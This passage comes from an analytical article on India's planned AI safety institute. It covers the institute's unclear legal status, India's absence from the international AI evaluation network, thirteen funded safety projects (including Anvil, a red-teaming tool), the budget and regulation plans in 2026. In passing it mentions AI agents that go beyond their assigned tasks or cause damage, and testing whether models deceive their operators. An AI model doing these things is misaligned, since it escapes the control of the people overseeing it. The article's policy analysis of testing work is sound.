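The Indian institute's lack of legal powers is its least unusual feature. The British institute couldn't require companies to provide their models either, but it tested five within about eight months of its launch. It had money, technical staff and the promises that companies made at Bletchley. India could seek similar promises, and it has bargaining power because it is one of the largest consumer markets for the major AI companies outside the United States. However, the institute would need someone to negotiate with the companies.

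Singapore is probably the most useful comparison. It designated an existing university centre as its institute, which costs little and avoids having to staff a new laboratory. India could have done the same with a group at one of its institutes of technology and added partners later. The American institute did have a large network, a consortium of more than 280 organisations by Sahiba's count, but it was built around an office in the standards agency.

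India is building an "AI safety institute" after two of the institutes it was modelled on, the British and the American, dropped "safety" from their names. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation cite the name changes as part of a worldwide move from regulation towards self-governance. That reads too much into the changes, because neither institute was a regulator under its old name.

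### The network India has not joined

The institutes' international network has changed in the same way. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* credits CAISI with founding it. In December 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced that the UK would take over as coordinator.

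India is not a member. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, published on 23 July 2026, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India does not appear to have joined since, although under *India AI Governance Guidelines* the institute is expected to represent the country there.

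A simple explanation for why India is not in the network is that it had no functioning body to send, though neither India nor the network has given a reason. India's absence from the leaders' texts at Seoul does not explain it, because Kenya did not sign the Seoul statement of intent and is a member, while Germany and Italy signed it and are not listed separately. Kenya's membership also makes it hard to argue that the network is closed to developing countries.

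Membership matters because the members test models together. In February 2025, eleven days after Vaishnaw's announcement, Australia's industry department published *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), about a joint exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Kenya took part. India could hardly have joined, since the exercise was finished before its institute had begun, but it hoped to lead on this subject. That July, the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) described a second exercise, which tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity weaknesses. India is not among the participants in that exercise either.

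Non-members can still use some of the network's results. The network wrote its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) for evaluators, and expects businesses and governments outside its membership to need good measurement too. India can adopt these methods without joining, but it has no say in what they are, the situation Indian advocates of a Southern agenda most wanted to avoid.

India is selective about which international AI bodies it joins. In November 2026 it joined an American-led pact, the San Francisco Declaration, which Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes as an agreement on infrastructure, supply chains and technology security. It stayed out of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China set up in Shanghai with 29 participating countries. The Week's opinion piece *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security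 concerns and geopolitical alignment as possible reasons, and warns that India risks isolation if it neither joins such bodies nor builds alternatives.

Foreign commentary has dealt more with India's general attitude to AI than with the institute. Eight months after the announcement, Anulekha Nandi of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, still referred to the institute's "proposed establishment" in *AI Governance in India* (2025), a briefing for the American National Bureau of Asian Research. In *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, analysts considered wider adoption and its consequences a more immediate concern for India than the risks of frontier AI. That view is close to the Indian government's position.

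During India's AI summit in February 2026, Rumman Chowdhury said that the tools for testing AI safety were scientifically inadequate and that no jurisdiction had found a governance model that works, according to Dasgupta's *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety* (2026). Chowdhury is an American specialist who has worked on AI safety policy at Twitter and for the US government. If she is right, India has less to copy than the advocates of a British-style institute suppose, and it would be harder for scattered Indian projects to produce reliable tools quickly.

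### Where the positions part

The disagreement about which risks should come first is partly about what testing can find. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation argue that talk of speculative existential risk distracted governments from discrimination and surveillance. They cite research on Indian hospitals where developers collected training data from patients during treatment, without informed or free consent. Laboratory tests of the resulting diagnostic model might not reveal how the data was collected. But studying welfare offices would not have predicted the damage that Ravindran and Joshi's agents did.

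But the contrast between present harms and frontier risks has become less useful. The attack on Hugging Face was a frontier risk that had already happened, and an Indian hospital or bank could be the next target. The two kinds of work compete mainly for staff, and a small institute would have to decide whom to hire first. Testing a speech system for caste or regional bias takes linguists, social scientists and local data, while testing an agent for hacking skills takes security engineers and a secure place to work.

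The joint exercises are good evidence that a network can test some models, since institutes on several continents worked to a common method. Australia drew on outside researchers for its part, including a unit of its national science agency, an arrangement close to the hub-and-spoke idea. Somebody still had to choose the tasks and make the results comparable. A developer might entrust an unreleased model to a single office with security staff and a contract, but probably not to a dozen universities and start-ups, some of which could be its competitors. India's design could therefore work for Mangalwedhe's bank or hospital but fail for the purposes Padmanabhuni has in mind.

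IFF would argue that the institute should have both independence and a statutory mandate. Independence matters even without enforcement powers, because a regulator can still issue fines when people distrust it, while an adviser relies on trust for its influence. Being hosted by a ministry need not prevent that independence, since the British institute is also part of a government. But the Indian institute would need the freedom to publish bad results about a model the IndiaAI Mission paid for, or a welfare system a ministry runs, without asking either for permission.

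## What had been funded and built by December 2026

By December 2026 the IndiaAI Mission was funding thirteen responsible-AI projects through its Safe and Trusted AI pillar. It had invited proposals for all thirteen before Vaishnaw announced the institute, though official accounts tend to list the projects beside the institute as though it ran them.

### Thirteen projects from two calls

The mission chose the first eight projects in October 2024. Inshorts' *Govt selects 8 responsible AI projects under IndiaAI mission*, a short news-digest item, reports that it had received more than 2,000 proposals. The second call opened on 10 December 2024, seven weeks before the January briefing. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that this call drew more than 400 proposals, and that five were selected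 in October 2025. The release describes all five but does not mention the institute.

Fewer than one in 250 proposals succeeded in the first call, and fewer than one in 80 in the second. This somewhat supports the government's premise that people who can do this work are spread across the country, although proposals are better evidence of interest than of ability. The pillar could probably have been several times larger without running out of applicants.

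The table lists nine of the thirteen. Its first-call entries come from SuperKalam's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026) and Ease My Prep's article of the same name (2026), both exam-coaching summaries of a July 2026 government release.

| Call | Team | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| First | IIT Jodhpur | Machine unlearning: making a trained model lose unwanted information |
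| First | NIT Raipur | Reducing bias in medical AI |
| First | IIT Delhi | Federated learning: training a shared model without pooling the private data |
| First | Defence Institute of Advanced Technology | Explainable AI for security |
| Second | IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras | Saakshya, a deepfake detector |
| Second | IIT Mandi and Himachal Pradesh's forensic service | AI Vishleshak, which detects deepfakes and forged signatures |
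| Second | IIT Kharagpur | Detecting faked voices in real time |
| Second | Digital Futures Lab and Karya | Gender bias in language models for farming |
| Second | Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad | Anvil, a tool for attacking generative AI systems to find their weaknesses |

Saakshya, whose name means "evidence", is a "multi-agent, RAG-enhanced framework" for detecting and governing deepfakes. In a multi-agent system, several AI programs divide up a job. With RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up documents before it answers. The ministry's release describes the project only by its title, so how these parts fit together is a guess. One agent might examine the lip movements in a fabricated video and another the voice, while a third looks up which rule the video breaks.

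Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation* reports Vaishnaw as saying that deepfake detectors under development at IIT Jodhpur already achieve high accuracy. He gave no figure, and one would be hard to interpret without knowing which fakes the researchers used. A detector trained on the output of older video generators may miss fakes from newer ones. AI Vishleshak's full title refers to this problem as "domain generalization" and also mentions resistance to deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The project's forensic partner could be an advantage, because a state forensic service handles disputed recordings and signatures from actual cases and has to explain its findings to a court.

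The farming project best fits the government's argument about local conditions. Digital Futures Lab, a research group, and Karya, which pays people in rural India to produce language data for AI, plan to evaluate gender bias in language models that advise farmers. They plan to publish the results as "digital public goods" that others can use for benchmarking. An evaluator could ask a chatbot the same question about a crop loan or a pest twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and compare the advice. In Hindi, many first-person verb forms reveal the speaker's gender even if she doesn't mention it, which a test translated from English could easily miss.

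Anvil comes closest to what the British institute does, since it is meant to probe AI systems for security weaknesses. But a testing programme also needs people to choose the models, run the tool and publish what they find.

It is harder to tell how much of this work is finished. *How IndiaAI’s New AI Solutions Will Make Tech More Trustworthy*, a blog post by the vendor Watsoo, reports that Kavita Bhatia, then the mission's chief operating officer, expected four of the first eight tools to be on the government's AIKosh portal by the end of the year, apparently 2025. In July 2026 SuperKalam still described the teams at Raipur, Delhi and Jodhpur as developing their tools. The number of projects did not change between October 2025 and October 2026.

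### The budget

The Safe and Trusted AI pillar's 20.46 crore rupees come to a little over two million US dollars for five years, or about 0.2% of the mission's budget (20.46 ÷ 10,371.92). The full breakdown appears in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a parliamentary report of March 2026. Computing power gets 4,563.36 crore, more than 220 times as much as safety. Even the line for overheads and contingency, at 102.69 crore, is five times the size of the safety pillar. (SuperKalam's summary tells exam candidates that the whole 10,371 crore goes to the pillar, which would make it the best-funded AI safety programme of any government by a wide margin.)

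The 20.46 crore allocated to the pillar is not the institute's own budget either. The cabinet approved the mission more than ten months before the institute was announced, and the allocation is the same in the 2026 report as in the government's 2024 answer to Parliament, so the government does not seem to have added money to the pillar for the institute. If the thirteen projects received the full 20.46 crore, they would average about 1.6 crore each and leave nothing for a director or staff. The institute might still draw on the mission's overheads or its subsidised GPUs.

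The government is willing to pay for large AI centres. New India Samachar (2026), an official magazine, gives the cost of a new AI centre of excellence at IIT Madras as 500 crore rupees, about 24 times the pillar's five-year allocation.

Meanwhile the mission as a whole has struggled to spend what it has. These figures, in crores of rupees, come from the parliamentary committee's review of the ministry's budget, the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026):

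| Financial year (from April) | Original budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025-26 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 by 31 December 2025 |
| 2026-27 | 1,000.00 | | |

The ministry asked for ₹2,000 crore for 2026-27 and got ₹1,000 crore. This was less than the original 2025-26 budget but more than the revised one, and almost four times what the mission spent in the first nine months of 2025-26. By the end of 2025, more than a third of the way through its five years, the mission had spent ₹276.10 crore in all, under 3% of its total budget.

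The ministry told the committee that the early phase had gone into "institutional setup", frameworks, consultations and operational guidelines, and that work had sped up in recent months. The finance ministry had cut budgets because of low spending in the first half of the year. So a general shortage of money does not explain why the institute had no office or staff of its own. The institute would need little compared with what the mission left unspent, but funding it would have required a decision to allocate some of that money.

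### The February 2026 summit and the parliamentary report

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, a successor to the Bletchley and Seoul meetings. According to a Press Information Bureau backgrounder, the summit aimed to "showcase applications and define AI pathways". Its principles include "People", which covers rights, access to services and trust, and "Planet", which covers energy-efficient AI. Outlook Business' *We are measuring AI's positive and negative impact on society* reports that Vaishnaw spoke at a side event about measuring both the good and the harm AI does to society, and gave farming, weather forecasting and climate change as examples of where it helps.

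According to SuperKalam's summary, the summit produced two texts, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments and a guidance note on AI governance. Frontier AI was therefore on the agenda, at least by name. The summary lists the institute separately and mentions no role for it in either text. Britain had used its own summit to turn a taskforce into an institute. India had an obvious chance to do the same in Delhi, with foreign governments and the large AI companies present, but did not take it.

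The parliamentary committee that published the budget figures had been taking evidence on AI since 9 January 2025, three weeks before Vaishnaw's announcement. In *Impact of Emergence of AI and Related Issues*, a summary for the research organisation PRS, Toppo (2026) reports that the committee identified deepfakes, cyber threats, AI surveillance and financial fraud as risks. It asked the government to speed up its amendments to the IT Rules, consider age limits on some platforms, and explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI. It also found that the main barriers to using AI widely were shortages of computing power, skills and data, and it wanted AI laboratories across the country. Toppo does not mention the safety institute. A short summary leaves things out, but an institute advising the government on these risks would have been hard to overlook.

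### Legal status

At an event before the summit, Vaishnaw called the institute "a virtual network of institutions, each working on a specific challenge", according to Zee Business, and contrasted this with countries that expect a law to ensure safety. Under this definition, the institute exists as soon as several universities are working on safety. It needs no building or director, and hardly needs a legal status. It is hard to see what the network adds to the grants, which the universities would have received anyway.

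Later official texts describe the institute in more definite terms. In March 2026 New India Samachar reported that it "is working to build AI safety, security, and trust" among its stakeholders. This is weak evidence that the institute was active, because much of the passage repeats what IndiaAI had published in January 2025. The magazine also reports eight projects under way and describes proposals on the second call's themes as still under evaluation, although the ministry had chosen five more projects five months earlier.

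The July 2026 release went further. Both exam-coaching summaries report that the government had set up the institute. Nadkarni, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also calls it "established". All three writers followed the government's account, so they do not independently confirm it. Nadkarni's list of the mission's achievements, based on information the government released that month, includes 9.3 million GPU hours, 686 fellowships, 27 data and AI laboratories and the thirteen projects, but no model that the institute had tested.

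Then on 7 October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said at a telecoms conference in New Delhi that the mission intended to add projects after the "formal constitution" of the institute, Business Standard reports. The phrase is the newspaper's paraphrase and may not reflect his exact words. But the mission incubates the institute, so he would be among the first to know if it already formally existed.

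An Indian ministry normally sets up a body by issuing an order that names its members and sets out its tasks. The government did this for the AI Governance and Economic Group in April 2026, so the procedure is no great obstacle. By 6 December, the government appears not to have issued such an order for the institute. The official statements are easiest to reconcile if "established" meant that the government had adopted the plan and was funding research under it. The institute existed in that sense in late 2026, but not as an organisation with a head who could sign a testing agreement with a developer or send staff to a joint exercise abroad.

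### The benchmark charge

Mayank Vatsa complained to Business Standard that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark" and that none of the scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India.

The first claim is too strong if taken literally. In 2024 researchers from IIT Bombay and Adobe published IndiBias, a set of English and Hindi sentences for testing whether a language model favours stereotypes about caste, religion, gender and other traits. If bias is a safety problem, as the Indian government has always maintained, IndiBias is a safety benchmark made largely in India. The farming project, which the ministry chose a year before Vatsa spoke, aims to produce material for another such benchmark. Vatsa may have meant safety in a narrower sense, such as whether a model will help with a cyberattack or deceive its operators. None of the projects in the table is a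 benchmark for that, although Anvil might help somebody build one.

Vatsa's second complaint is more serious. A university group cannot make companies use its benchmark, but a national institute could ask for the results before a ministry buys a system. It could also keep some of the questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. Vatsa's own institution, IIT Jodhpur, is involved in at least two of the thirteen projects.

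### Regulation, September to December 2026

While the institute waited for its order, the government moved towards a law. Nadkarni reports that on 9 July 2026 S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said it would consult different groups and start drafting AI rules. Later that month Ojha (2026) wrote in *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी*, a Hindi report for Business Standard, that the law might include a broad risk framework for companies that launch new AI services in India. Somebody would have to work out what the framework required of a particular chatbot or agent and how to check it, which is the kind of work the November 2025 guidelines give the institute.

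On 17 September Vaishnaw called AI safety "a very complex thing" and argued that it is much easier to imagine what being safe would involve with a physical technology such as nuclear power. Four days later, in Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), the ministry sources who saw no need for India to slow down explained that "we are not at the frontier end of it".

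The two positions are compatible, since a country can worry about a technology without thinking its own research is the source of the danger. The sources promised stricter rules on reporting deadlines and content, which would cover AI agents that go beyond their assigned tasks. Faster reports are useful only if the government has people who can read a record of an agent's actions and understand what went wrong. The planned institute would have been a natural place for them to work.

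On 8 October, the day after Shrivastava's remark, Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper and called safety "the most important point", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reported that he expected industry to carry out "a bulk of these regulations". He also announced a list of approved companies, and only those companies could bid for AI projects in central and state government departments. The list could matter more than the consultation paper, because a company that wants government contracts has a strong reason to submit its system for testing. That could give a testing body access to models without any new legal power, though the government would first need a body that could do the tests.

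EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that on 23 October Vaishnaw again argued for a law and urged the countries with the three or four leading AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. As recently as December 2025, the government had told the Rajya Sabha that no single law across all sectors was needed at that stage. The proposal for shared principles is odd given that India is not in the international network of institutes, which already works on common evaluation methods.

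Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) reports that on 31 October Krishnan launched one part of the techno-legal programme, a handbook on applying India's data-sharing architecture to AI training. The guidelines had suggested this idea a year earlier. The handbook covers privacy and access to data, but not how to test the models that companies train on that data.

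The consultation paper had still not appeared in early December. Hindustan Times reported the ministry's explanation that advanced AI models had developed further. This is a reasonable excuse, because rules drafted around the models of early October could have looked dated two months later. But in September the ministry's sources had treated frontier models as a reason for other countries to consider a pause, and now developments in such models were delaying India's own rules.
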